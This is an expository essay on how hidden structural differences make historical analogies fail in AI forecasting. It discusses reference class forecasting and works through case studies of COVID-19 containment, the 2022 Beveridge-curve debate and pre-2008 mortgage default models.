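# Hidden structural differences that make historical analogies fail in AI forecasting

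## Why AI forecasts lean on the past, and what a precedent can support

AI forecasters try to estimate what artificial intelligence will be able to do, by when, and how it will affect economies and governments. They use surveys of researchers, betting markets and mathematical models, but they also rely heavily on precedents. A precedent is a past case, or set of cases, used as the basis for a forecast. For example, a forecaster might argue that AI will take decades to have its effect because electricity took decades to change how factories worked, or that governments will leave AI alone because they mostly left the internet alone. Both arguments depend on the usually unstated assumption that whatever produced the old outcome is still at work.

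The economist Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, looks to history even though a transformative technology is by definition something nobody has seen before, because the last two centuries contain many other radical technologies whose arrivals may have something in common. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think forecasters use history for more than illustration. They argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree mostly about how technology develops over the long run, and only secondarily about the AI systems themselves. That seems too strong for the field as a whole, since researchers also dispute whether present methods will keep improving with more computing power, and experiments can settle part of that. Their claim fits arguments about what happens once the technology exists much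 better.

Most of the comparisons address three questions. The first is diffusion, the spread of a technology from first use to routine use across an economy, and the favorite precedent is electrification in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The second is takeoff speed, or how fast AI capability grows once AI does much of the work of improving AI. The usual precedent is Moore's law, the long run of regular doublings in the number of transistors on a chip, which Fisher and Severini trace through decades of predictions of runaway progress. The third is regulation, where the most common precedent is the atomic bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history.

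A precedent that bears on one of these questions may not bear on the others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, treats diffusion and takeoff separately because capability could advance rapidly inside a few laboratories while the economy outside barely changed. The slow spread of electric motors is some evidence about how quickly offices and hospitals will adopt AI, but hardly any about how quickly capability will advance inside the laboratories.

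### Reference class forecasting

The most disciplined way of using the past came out of research on plans that went wrong. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) gave the example of a publisher forecasting the sales of a new novel, who may know both the particulars of the book (author, style, plot) and how novels generally sell. People rely on the particulars, even when these are thin, and neglect the general record even when they have it. Planners do the same, and Kahneman and Tversky called the result the planning fallacy. A builder goes through the schedule, finds no single step likely to fail, and promises a date, but the building will be late if anything goes wrong. If there are ten independent hazards, each with a 5 percent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40 percent. Their remedy was to ask how long such projects usually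 take instead of trying to imagine how this one might fail.

In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, the planning scholar Flyvbjerg (2006) retells Kahneman's own story about this. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. Someone asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. About 40 percent had never finished, and the expert could not recall any of the rest taking less than seven years. Kahneman's team did not look better than the others. It carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and hardly anyone used the curriculum.

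Flyvbjerg sets out the remedy as a procedure of three steps, under the name reference class forecasting:

1. Choose the reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that the spread of their outcomes can serve as a forecast. It has to be large enough to yield statistics and narrow enough that its members really are comparable, and these demands pull against each other.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in the class. How often a given outcome occurred is its base rate; for the curriculum team, the base rate of never finishing was about 40 percent.
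3. Place the new case in that distribution.

A forecaster usually knows something particular about the new case. Kahneman and Tversky start at the class average and move toward the forecaster's own estimate, but only as far as the forecaster's accuracy warrants. Suppose a publisher's gut estimate for a book is 12,000 copies, books of its kind sell 4,000 on average, and the publisher can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so Kahneman and Tversky convert the 80 percent into a score from 0 for chance to 1 for perfection, which here is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast moves 0.6 of the way from 4,000 to 12,000, which gives 8,800 copies. A publisher with no skill should forecast 4,000 for every book. Someone forecasting AI would struggle to estimate that score. As Sarma and colleagues observe, even experts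 have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level), so nobody knows how far their particular knowledge should move a forecast from the class average.

Flyvbjerg recommended the method because planners tend to err in the same direction. Rail projects in his data cost on average 44.7 percent more than forecast and drew 51.4 percent fewer passengers. Across 70 years of cost records, the errors did not scatter around zero or shrink as techniques improved, which they would have done if the cause were poor data or crude models. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberately low cost estimates by people who want their own project funded. A forecast based on finished projects avoids both because it doesn't rely on the planners' expectations.

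Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 studies of the method, many of them on construction, transport and energy, and found generally favorable results with some exceptions. In one comparison, it beat other methods only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. In Iceland, where forecasts for transport projects were already fairly accurate, a researcher saw no clear reason to adopt it. So the method's good record comes largely from fields where past cases closely match the new one and forecasts have a known bias to correct. Past cases match AI only loosely, and people still disagree about whether AI forecasters tend to predict developments too early or too late. Flyvbjerg himself concedes that a reference class is harder to choose for an unfamiliar technology, and that the method can miss outcomes that have no precedent.

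### Three things that people call the outside view

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes planners as taking an inside view when they treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The opposite, the outside view, originally meant reference class forecasting. In arguments about AI, people now also say "outside view" when they defer to a survey of experts, adjust a guess to offset a bias they suspect in their friends, or report that a claim sounds like science fiction. None of these uses involves a set of past cases. When people do use the phrase for reasoning from the past, it can mean base rates, trends or analogies, which deserve quite different amounts of trust.

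A base rate comes from counting many cases. The curriculum expert supplied one, and the experimental and practical evidence for the outside view mostly supports using base rates.

Extrapolating a trend means continuing the line through one series of measurements. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, where length is the time a human professional would need. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Sarma and colleagues note that continuing the whole series puts week-long projects within reach in the late 2020s, while continuing only the steeper recent stretch puts them within reach as early as late 2026 or early 2027. The forecast therefore depends on where the line starts. The data points in a trend also all come from one process, and the extrapolation holds only as long as that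 process lasts. Fisher and Severini recount that at the start of the twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams built a general law of acceleration on the doubling rate of coal extraction. He extended the law to human thought, though the coal figures gave no basis for this, and predicted that progress would go vertical by 2025 at the latest.

An analogy rests on one case or a few. "AI is the new electricity" is an analogy, whatever its user calls it. As a rough test, past cases form a real reference class for a new case if it differs from them no more than they differ from one another. A new rail line easily passes this test when compared with earlier lines, but AI probably fails it when compared with electricity and the personal computer.

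Analogy is the weakest of the three even when the resemblance is good. A single case can't show how often things turn out otherwise or, on its own, which of its features produced the outcome. The forecaster also picked it knowing how it ended. Someone who expects slow change can choose electricity, someone who expects fast change can choose the internet, and both can describe the history accurately. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports that 39 to 45 percent of adults were using generative AI in its fifth and sixth years, while internet access reached that share of households in year five and electric service in year 26.

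Nuclear analogies can still be useful despite the large differences between bombs and software. Hatz finds scholars using nuclear history to describe strategic rivalry, to warn against approaches that failed, and to make radical proposals acceptable to discuss. A single case can also refute a claim that something never happens. In the years after 1945 the great powers seriously discussed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international organization, so anyone who thinks governments would never consider this for AI has to account for that episode. The plan failed, but one failure in one attempt is compatible with almost any rate of success, so we can't estimate from it how likely such a plan is to succeed.

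### Hidden differences

Every new case differs from its precedents in countless ways, most of them harmless. Suppose a gardener's plum tree has cropped heavily for ten summers. She moves house, plants the same variety in similar soil and sun, and expects plums. The new garden has a brick wall where the old one had a hedge, but this difference in appearance doesn't affect the crop. The new garden is also colder in spring. That is a structural difference, meaning a difference in the process that produces the outcome, and because she has noticed it, she expects a later and smaller crop. The tree bears no fruit at all, because she missed a second structural difference. Her variety sets fruit only with pollen from another kind of plum, which came from a neighbor's tree at the old house, and her new neighbors have no plum tree.

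The neighbor's tree was the deciding factor, meaning that the precedent would have had a different outcome without it. The tree's absence from the new street is a hidden difference, meaning a structural difference that the forecaster either did not notice or did not think relevant.

Ten years of harvest records could not show the gardener that her tree needed the neighbor's tree to bear fruit, and thirty years could not have either, because the neighbor's tree was there every year. Records from fifty different gardens would have helped her more. In some of those gardens, a tree like hers stood alone and bore nothing, and the records would have included those failures even if nobody knew the cause. This is a large part of the advantage a base rate has over an analogy or a single long series. The advantage disappears when every case in the class has the deciding factor and the new case lacks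 it.

Well-documented forecasts in other fields have failed this way, and the worry is that AI forecasts will too. When past technologies spread, people did the work of fitting them into firms. According to Sarma and colleagues, those who expect rapid change argue that sufficiently capable AI could do much of this work itself. If they are right, adding the telephone and the tractor to the reference class would not help, because people did that work for those technologies too. Whether they are right depends on AI and on firms, so a longer list of old technologies will not settle it.

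Evidence cited by Kahneman and Tversky suggests that forecasters who give up on precedents and reason only from what researchers know about AI will tend to be overconfident. Kahneman and Tversky accept that some questions have no usable record behind them, such as the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of a cure for leukemia. But in the studies they cite, when people gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the true value, typically more than a quarter of the ranges missed, where one in fifty should have. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature did much better. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to facing the same sort of situation repeatedly and promptly learning the outcome, which nobody forecasting AI takeoff gets to do.

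Forecasters who reason directly about AI still rely on precedent, but it is harder to inspect than in an explicit analogy. Those who derive progress from computing power assume that the relation measured between the two in earlier systems will continue. Someone who guesses how fast hospitals will adopt AI is drawing on a sense of how hospitals adopt anything new.

When a question has no record of past cases, Kahneman and Tversky advise changing it to one that does. The cost of developing a novel product has no obvious reference class, since every novel product is different, but the percentage by which development projects overrun their budgets does. The same approach works on some AI questions. There is no record of AI transforming medicine, but many past diagnostic tools have gone from approval to routine use, and a forecaster could measure how long they took. The new question is narrower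 than the original, and whatever it leaves out is a good place to start looking for a hidden difference.

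## Three forecasts from precedent that failed, and what each one missed

Few long-range forecasts about AI have come due, so the best examples of hidden differences making a forecast fail come from other fields. The three here concern an epidemic, a labor market and a mortgage market. In each case, well-informed people argued from a close precedent, and enough time has passed to see what happened. Because all three forecasts failed, they can show how a precedent misleads but not how often.

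### SARS as a guide to COVID-19

SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, emerged in China in November 2002 and spread to 26 countries. It had no vaccine or specific treatment. Health authorities watched for people with symptoms, isolated them quickly, traced and quarantined their contacts, and in some places quarantined whole communities. By July 2003 they had stopped all human-to-human transmission, after 8,098 cases and 774 deaths.

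In December 2019 a related virus appeared in Wuhan, and the Chinese authorities used the same tools on a far larger scale. By January 30, 2020, they had traced 113,579 close contacts and extended a lockdown to more than 60 million residents of over 20 cities. The forecast behind this effort was an expectation rather than a published probability. Wilder-Smith, Chiew and Lee (2020) wrote on March 5, in *Can we contain the COVID-19 outbreak with the same measures*, that China was making these sacrifices because "the memories of SARS fuel hope that containment is feasible."

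SARS looked like an excellent precedent for COVID-19. The two viruses have genomes that are 86 percent similar and enter human cells through the same receptor, and symptoms of both diseases take a median of about five days to appear. The diseases also seemed about equally contagious. Epidemiologists measure contagiousness by the basic reproduction number, R0, which is how many people one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nobody intervenes. The initial estimate for COVID-19 was 2.2, and estimates for SARS ranged from 2.2 to 3.6, which suggested that COVID-19 would be no harder to stop than SARS and might be easier.

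Epidemiologists had known since 2004 that R0 alone can't determine whether public health workers can stop an outbreak just by isolating people who have symptoms and tracing their contacts. Fraser, Riley and colleagues showed in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* that this also depends on θ (theta), the share of transmission that happens while the infected person has no symptoms.

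The reasoning is short. Plot how infectious a person is at each moment after infection, and the area under the curve is R0. Symptoms start partway along. θ is the fraction of the area that comes before them, plus whatever comes from people who never develop symptoms at all. If health workers isolate every patient the moment symptoms appear, they remove all the transmission after that point and none of the transmission before it. Each patient then infects R0 × θ others instead of R0, and the outbreak dies out if

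R0 × θ < 1

or, in words, if patients on average infect fewer than one person each before they fall ill. Real isolation is imperfect. If it removes only a fraction ε of the transmission after symptoms, each patient infects R0 × (1 − ε + εθ) others.

For SARS, Fraser and colleagues took an R0 of 2 to 4 from the Hong Kong outbreak and estimated that θ, the share of transmission that occurs before symptoms, was below 11 percent. Patients shed the most virus five to ten days after they fell ill, and nobody had confirmed a case of transmission before symptoms. The 11 percent is an upper bound, because they chose assumptions that made θ as large as the data allowed. With an R0 of 3, perfect isolation after symptoms leaves each patient infecting an average of at most 3 × 0.11 = 0.33 others. Isolation that removed only three quarters of the transmission after symptoms would still have kept that number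 just under 1, so the authorities could make many mistakes and still control SARS.

For COVID-19, Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms*, put θ, the share of transmission from people without symptoms, at 59 percent. With an R0 of 2.5, which lies between the initial estimate and the median of 2.79 in a February 2020 review, isolating every patient as soon as symptoms began would have left a reproduction number of 2.5 × 0.59, or about 1.5. Each round of infections would still have been about one and a half times as large as the last.

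The 59 percent is an estimate from a simple model, not a direct measurement. Johansson and colleagues assumed that people are most infectious around the day when symptoms typically start, that 30 percent of infected people never develop symptoms, and that these people are 75 percent as infectious as the rest. They then account for 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.70), or 24 percent, of transmission, and people who have yet to fall ill account for another 35 percent. The total would be 67 percent if infectiousness peaked a day earlier and 51 percent if it peaked a day later.

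The forecast depends on whether θ, the share of transmission from people without symptoms, exceeds 1/R0, which is 40 percent when R0 is 2.5. Most of the combinations of assumptions that Johansson and colleagues tried put θ above 50 percent. Their most conservative one, with a late peak in infectiousness and no infections that stayed asymptomatic, put it at a little over 25 percent. At that value, perfect isolation of people with symptoms would have worked, so the conclusion depends on evidence about when people are infectious as well as on the algebra.

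In January 2020, forecasters could certainly have known that θ mattered, but not its value for the new virus. Fraser and colleagues had urged that measuring θ be a priority in any outbreak of a new pathogen, and had pointed out that tracing the contacts of the first few hundred patients would in principle be enough. They had also estimated θ for pandemic influenza at 30 to 50 percent, so a forecaster who looked at respiratory viruses as a class, and not at SARS alone, would have known that it can be large. Evidence about the new virus arrived fast. Early modelers noticed that the average time from one infection to the next was shorter than the average time from one person's symptoms to the next person's, which can only happen if people often pass the virus on before they feel ill. By the time Wilder-Smith and colleagues wrote, evidence from exported cases pointed the same way, and they warned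 that success would depend on the differences between the diseases and not the similarities.

They listed other differences too. Wuhan is a transport hub of more than 11 million people, and 5 million had left just before the lockdown. SARS had spread mainly inside hospitals, whereas COVID-19 was spreading through the community. About 81 percent of confirmed patients had a mild or less severe form of the disease, and many of these people never reached a doctor. This last difference also affects θ. In the 2004 framework, a delay between symptoms and isolation raises the effective θ, because the share of transmission that occurs before isolation matters, whatever the reason for the delay.

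The virus went on to kill millions of people and still circulates. In *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues call transmission from people without symptoms a key reason why COVID-19 did not end as SARS did. They treat R0 and θ only as a useful rule of thumb, because a virus that passes quickly from person to person spreads faster than contact tracers can follow it, even when both numbers are favorable. Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and China pursued local elimination for a time, with measures that went far beyond isolating the sick. So the hope of containment was not absurd, but it was wrong to expect the measures that were sufficient for SARS to work again.

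### The soft landing of 2022

In the summer of 2022, US inflation was at its highest in four decades, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to bring it down. Employers had about two open jobs for every unemployed person. The Fed hoped employers would respond to higher rates by withdrawing job openings instead of firing people, an outcome economists call a soft landing.

Economists judge such hopes with the Beveridge curve, which plots job vacancies against unemployment. It slopes downward because unemployment is low when openings are plentiful. In *Bad news for the Fed from the Beveridge space*, Blanchard, Domash and Summers (2022) studied past episodes in which vacancies had fallen a long way and concluded that unemployment would have to rise significantly. They wrote that the Fed's hope "flies in the face of historical empirical evidence." Money and Banking's *Can vacancies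 plunge without a significant rise of unemployment?*, a commentary from July 24, 2022, reached the same conclusion from data going back to 1950, finding that a painless fall in vacancies was possible in theory but very unlikely given the record.

The reply came within days. Figura and Waller (2022), in *What does the Beveridge curve tell us*, accepted the record and disputed what followed from it. (Waller was one of the Fed's governors, so he had a stake in the answer.) They built the curve up from flows of people. Each month a share s of employed people lose or leave a job and become unemployed, and a share f of unemployed people find one. If U is the unemployment rate, the flow in is s × (1 − U) and the flow out is f × U. Unemployment settles where the flows match, which gives U = s / (s + f). The job finding rate f depends in turn on how many openings there are per job seeker, so that

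U = s / (s + μ(V/U)^σ)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- U is the unemployment rate, as a share of the labor force.
- V is the vacancy rate. V/U is then the number of openings per unemployed person.
- s is the separation rate, the share of employed people who become unemployed in a month. Figura and Waller set it at 1.1 percent.
- μ (mu) is matching efficiency, or how well the people looking for work suit the jobs on offer. Their estimate from 2009 to 2019 was 0.27.
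- σ (sigma) is how strongly the chance of finding a job responds to V/U. They estimated 0.3, at which a doubling of openings per job seeker raises the job finding rate by only about 23 percent.

U appears on both sides of the equation, so one solves it by trial. With these values, a vacancy rate of 7 percent, roughly where it stood in July 2022, goes with unemployment of about 3.1 percent. Cutting vacancies to 4.6 percent, the level before the pandemic, raises unemployment to about 3.7 percent. A further cut of the same size, to 2.2 percent, raises it to about 4.9 percent. When employers are competing for few job seekers, most openings stay unfilled anyway, so withdrawing some of them leaves few people without a job. Withdrawing the same number when openings are scarce leaves more people without one. On a plot with vacancies on the vertical axis, the curve is steep at the top and flatter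 lower down.

Figura and Waller varied σ up to 0.45 and let matching efficiency fall by as much as 20 percent, the drop Blanchard and colleagues had estimated. They then asked what would happen if layoffs rose as well.

| Vacancy rate falls from | Separation rate | Rise in unemployment, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 7% to 4.6% | stays at 1.1% | 0.58 to 1.37 |
| 4.6% to 2.2% | stays at 1.1% | 1.27 to 3.56 |
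| 7% to 4.6% | rises by 10% | 1.08 to 2.23 |
| 7% to 4.6% | rises by 25% | 1.86 to 3.58 |
| 7% to 4.6% | rises by 50% | 3.20 to 5.96 |

Layoffs are the key factor. Separations rose about 20 percent from 2000 to 2002 and 50 percent from 2007 to 2009, while employers were also withdrawing openings. A line through the historical points combines both effects, so it is flatter than it would be if only vacancies had changed. Blanchard and colleagues left separations out of their version of the curve and held hiring fixed along it, so they could not separate the two effects. Figura and Waller expected layoffs to stay low because a vacancy rate of 4.6 percent is still high by historical standards, and layoffs usually climb only when demand for labor is weak. They said there would be no soft landing if separations rose by a quarter or more.

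Both sides knew that the number of job openings was unusual, and Blanchard and colleagues cited it as a sign that the labor market was overheating. Both sides also agreed that the Beveridge curve bends. But the pessimists did not think it relevant that most of the past episodes had begun lower down the curve, where it is flatter. This is a hidden difference in the sense defined earlier, even though it was plainly visible.

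The optimists admitted that they were predicting something without precedent, but argued that "something unprecedented can occur because the labor market is in an unprecedented situation." That argument alone could be used to defend almost any forecast. It deserved more weight here because the optimists supported it with an equation that used values from ordinary years, and because they had said which development would prove them wrong.

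By the middle of 2024 the US vacancy rate was back to about 4.6 percent. Unemployment had risen from about 3.5 percent to a little over 4 percent, with no recession and few layoffs. It then drifted up to about 4.5 percent by late 2025, still below the 5 percent that Figura and Waller had set as the limit of a soft landing. The rise up to 2024 falls near the bottom of the range they gave for unchanged layoffs. The forecast from history was wrong, but this is only one outcome, and a second explanation also fits it. If job seekers and openings matched better as the disruption of the pandemic faded, the whole curve would have shifted inward, which would also have kept unemployment low.

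### Mortgage default models before 2008

Lenders, rating agencies and regulators used statistical models to estimate how many home loans would default. Modelers measured how often past borrowers with given characteristics had defaulted and applied those rates to new loans. This is close to the reference class forecasting that Flyvbjerg recommends, and the class contained hundreds of thousands of loans, so the method should have been about as safe as forecasting from the past can be.

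In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) tested how well a model based on past subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records) would have predicted later defaults. They used 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000 to fit a model of the same general type as the one at the rating agency Standard & Poor's. Its inputs were the borrower's credit score, the loan's size relative to the house's value, the interest rate, the loan type and how much paperwork the borrower had supplied. They then applied the unchanged model to loans from the next six years and compared its predictions with the share of borrowers who defaulted within 24 months.

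| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Shortfall, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The model's predictions fell for most of the period while its errors grew. On paper, borrowers were improving, as their average credit score rose from 603 in 2000 to 636 in 2006.

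Rajan and colleagues attribute the growing error to a change in what lenders bothered to learn about borrowers. In 1997 lenders securitized about 30 percent of new subprime loans, meaning they sold them to investors in bundles. By 2006 the share was almost 85 percent. Suppose two applicants have the same credit score and want the same loan, but one of them is about to lose her job. A loan officer can learn that by talking to her. A bank that will hold the loan for years has good reason to have that conversation, but a bank that will sell the loan next month does not, because the investor sees only the score and the other figures on the form, can't verify the officer's impression, and pays the same price for both loans. So the bank that plans to sell skips the conversation and lends to both applicants.

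Economists call the figures on the form hard information and the officer's impression soft information. In the older data, a loan officer had also looked over the borrowers who scored 600, but in the later data no officer had. The modelers' records didn't show this change because they had never included soft information.

Three checks support this account. If lenders had stopped using soft information, interest rates should have come to depend more on the form. Credit score and loan size relative to house value explained 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and 50 percent in 2006. Errors should also be larger where soft information matters most. For 2006 loans, even with a model that Rajan and colleagues updated every year, the average error was 20.1 percentage points for borrowers who had supplied little paperwork and 9.8 points for those who had documented their income and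 assets. Finally, a model built on the earliest loans should do well while lenders' habits remain the same, and it missed by less than one point for loans from 1999 and 2000 with little paperwork.

Falling house prices are the obvious rival explanation. Rajan and colleagues tested it by refitting the model each year on all earlier loans, then giving it the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. Refitting cut the error for 2006 loans from 25.5 points to 15.1, and adding house prices cut it to 6.1. For 2005 loans, the error fell from 14.7 to 8.3 and then to 4.9. House prices thus account for a large part of the errors on the later loans, but for little of the error on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising.

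*Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, by Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, attributes the crisis almost entirely to house prices. It found that a forecaster using only data from before 2005 would have predicted a large wave of foreclosures if they had known the future path of prices. In 2005 a large investment bank estimated in a report that a typical bundle of subprime loans would lose 17 percent if house prices fell by 5 percent over its life. By late 2008 market prices implied losses of 18.3 percent. But the bank had given the 5 percent fall in prices a probability of 5 percent, against 50 percent for price growth of 5 percent. In this account, analysts at the time knew how borrowers would behave but underestimated the chance that prices would fall.

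Other evidence also suggests that securitization was not the whole story. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested default models on loans from 2004 to 2016 and found that they did badly even after 2008, when private securitization had almost vanished. Something else must have been changing the relation between a borrower's details and the risk of default in those years. Elul (2015), in *Securitization and Mortgage Default*, compared loans that lenders had sold privately with similar loans they had kept. Among prime adjustable-rate mortgages, the sold loans became delinquent at a 30 percent higher rate, which fits the theory that securitization made lenders careless. Among subprime mortgages, the market the theory is meant to explain, the baseline estimates showed a lower rate for the sold loans. This is evidence against the theory but may not refute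 it. If a lender does not know in advance which loans it will sell, it will skip the conversation with the borrower for all of them, and the loans it keeps will be no better than the ones it sells.

Changes in lenders' behavior probably made the models less accurate from about 2001, and falling house prices then made the errors disastrous. Gerardi and colleagues concede that their own models also often underpredicted defaults, and that no existing research could determine whether the cause was hidden carelessness in lending or a poor model of how borrowers respond to falling prices.

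Forecasters had both a general warning and specific signs of the problem. The economist Robert Lucas had argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from past behavior break down when people's incentives change. In 2003, credit score and relative loan size already explained 32 percent of the variation in interest rates, and by the end of that year the first table of defaults on 2001 loans would have shown the shortfall. Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 percent in November 2007. By then, an index of the supposedly safest subprime securities was well into a fall that reached about 45 percent in eight months.

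### Three kinds of difference

SARS and COVID-19 fell on opposite sides of a threshold. If θ is the share of transmission that occurs before or without symptoms, perfect isolation of symptomatic cases ends an outbreak when R0 × θ is below 1, but the outbreak keeps growing when the product is even slightly above 1. Below the threshold, changes in θ hardly affect the final result. With an R0 of 3, θ for SARS could have been almost three times its estimated ceiling, and perfect isolation would still have ended the outbreak. A forecast based on a closely matching disease can therefore be completely wrong, because a single difference between the two diseases can reverse the outcome.

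In 2022, the labor market was at a different point on the curve relating vacancies to unemployment than in past cases. The curve's slope changes gradually, with no threshold, so forecasts from precedent got the direction right but the size wrong. Unemployment rose as vacancies fell, as it always had, but by much less. Averages over past cases are especially prone to this error when the new case lies outside the range those cases cover.

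The mortgage forecasts failed because behavior changed, which is the most troublesome kind of hidden difference. In the other two cases, a forecaster with the right formula needed only to put in the new number, since Fraser's condition holds for both coronaviruses and the equation for unemployment may well hold at both ends of the curve. The mortgage modelers had no new number to put in, because the same credit score now went with a different risk. More history wouldn't necessarily have helped. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer record can make matters worse by mixing data from before and after the change. Kiefer and Mayock, however, found that training on a mix of good and bad times made the traditional models steadier, though it did little for a machine learning method.

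The mortgage models may also have contributed to their own failure. Investors will buy thousands of loans from strangers only if they share a trusted way of valuing them, and a default model that fits the past provides one. The model had worked because lenders also cared about factors it left out. Once investors paid according to the model's inputs, lenders had little reason to keep doing so.

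## How to search for a hidden difference

In all three failed forecasts, evidence that would have exposed the problem was available before the outcome, but the forecasters mostly had no reason to look for it. The four-step procedure below gives forecasters a reason to look. The forecaster writes down the argument, sorts the features of the two cases, asks six questions that tend to turn up differences, and measures whatever factor the questions point to.

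### Why a careful person overlooks them

Part of the trouble is how people recall precedents. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, gave 30 MIT students a booklet of 32 short stories. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. She gives him a few of hers, and he gratefully promises never to shoot at a hawk again. About a week later, the students read 18 new stories and wrote down any old story that each one reminded them of.

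Some of the new stories kept the old plot but changed the characters. In one, a small country attacked with badly aimed missiles sells its computers to the attacker, who promises to leave it in peace. Others kept the characters but changed the plot. In one, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman in return for a promise, and he later shoots her with a bolt fitted with those feathers. The rest shared only single events with the original. Afterward the students rated each pair for soundness, meaning how well a reader could draw conclusions about one story from the other.

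| What the new story shared with the old one | Old story recalled | Soundness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar characters and events, different plot | 78% | 2.80 |
| Same plot and similar events, different characters | 44% | 4.40 |
| Similar events only | 25% | 2.74 |

The students most readily remembered matches that they themselves thought poor. In a second experiment the gap was wider, with students recalling 53 percent of the stories with similar characters and 12 percent of the stories with the same plot. They had not simply forgotten the plots. When another group chose between two new stories that both had the right sort of characters, they picked the one with the right plot 82 percent of the time. When both stories had unfamiliar characters, a similar group chose correctly 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

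Later work has narrowed this finding. Raynal, Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the "retrieval gap"*, gave 81 students one-sentence anecdotes about familiar situations in unusual settings, such as making up an excuse to avoid a painter's exhibition. For each anecdote, students recalled an average of 0.46 memories with the same structure in a different setting, and only 0.04 that shared the setting alone. Raynal and colleagues suggest that surface likeness dominates only when people have no familiar category for the situation. That seems right, but it helps forecasters little, because far fewer people have a category for outbreaks that spread before symptoms appear, or for products that sell badly until buyers own something else, than for excuses.

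A second reason, which these experiments did not test, is that a forecaster knows how the precedent ended but has seen only part of the new case. Gentner's students could judge soundness because they had both plots in front of them. For a forecaster, the easiest way to fill in the rest of the new case is to copy it from the precedent.

A hint can make people much more likely to use a relevant comparison. Gentner and colleagues recount studies by Gick and Holyoak in which people had to find a way to destroy a tumor with rays without harming the flesh around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different sides. About 10 percent of people found it unaided, about 30 percent after reading a story about soldiers converging on a fort, and about 75 percent when the experimenters also hinted that the story might be relevant.

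### Step 1: Write the argument in four sentences

The forecaster writes one sentence each for the precedent, its outcome, the mechanism that produced the outcome, and the forecast. Suppose that she wants to know how many clinics will be using a new AI program for reading X-rays five years after it goes on sale. (The case and all its numbers are invented.) She writes:

1. Fifteen years ago, clinics could buy an earlier program that read X-rays.
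2. After five years, 26 percent of them were using it.
3. The others held back because their doctors did not trust a machine's reading.
4. About 26 percent of clinics will be using the new program after five years, because doctors are still wary.

The mechanism is the hard part, and people often just restate the outcome. "SARS ended because health authorities contained it" gives a forecaster nothing to check. "SARS ended because health workers isolated patients before they had infected many others" is a claim about timing, which she can investigate for a new virus. A forecaster who can think of two mechanisms should write down both, since each will lead her to check different facts.

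It also helps to restate the mechanism without the field's own nouns, for example as "buyers held back because they did not trust the product." A forecaster who thinks only in terms of "AI," "X-ray" and "clinic" will mostly recall other medical software. In *Reviving inert knowledge*, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) found that people who had abstracted the common structure of several cases were better at recalling others that shared it.

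### Step 2: Sort the features

The philosopher Mary Hesse devised a layout for such comparisons in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces her simplest example, a table for considering whether there might be humans on the moon. The table lists Earth and the moon as both spherical, Earth as having an atmosphere and the moon as having none, and Earth as having humans, with a question mark for the moon.

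Hesse called the shared features the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the familiar case that are not yet known to hold or fail in the new one. The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced these terms in 1921, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013).

She set three requirements for an acceptable argument from analogy. The two cases must share observable features. The features within each case must be causally connected, not coincidental. And no essential feature of the familiar case may be *known* to be missing from the new one. The argument that there are humans on the moon fails the last requirement because the moon has no air. But an astronomer who did not know whether the moon had air could have made the same argument and met all three requirements.

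That is why hidden differences are usually in the neutral part. They can also be among the known differences, if the forecaster noticed one but dismissed it, as the pessimists of 2022 did with the unusually high number of job openings. So she should also reread the list of known differences and ask why she thought each one was harmless.

The neutral part is hard to use in practice because people usually fill in the unknowns with assumptions and then forget that they did. The Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986), a book on how officials use and misuse history. As Donato (2024) explains in *A Framework for Foresight*, they told decision makers to list what is known, what is unclear and what they presume, then to list the likenesses and differences whenever somebody offers an analogy. For each presumption, they recommended asking what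 new evidence would change it.

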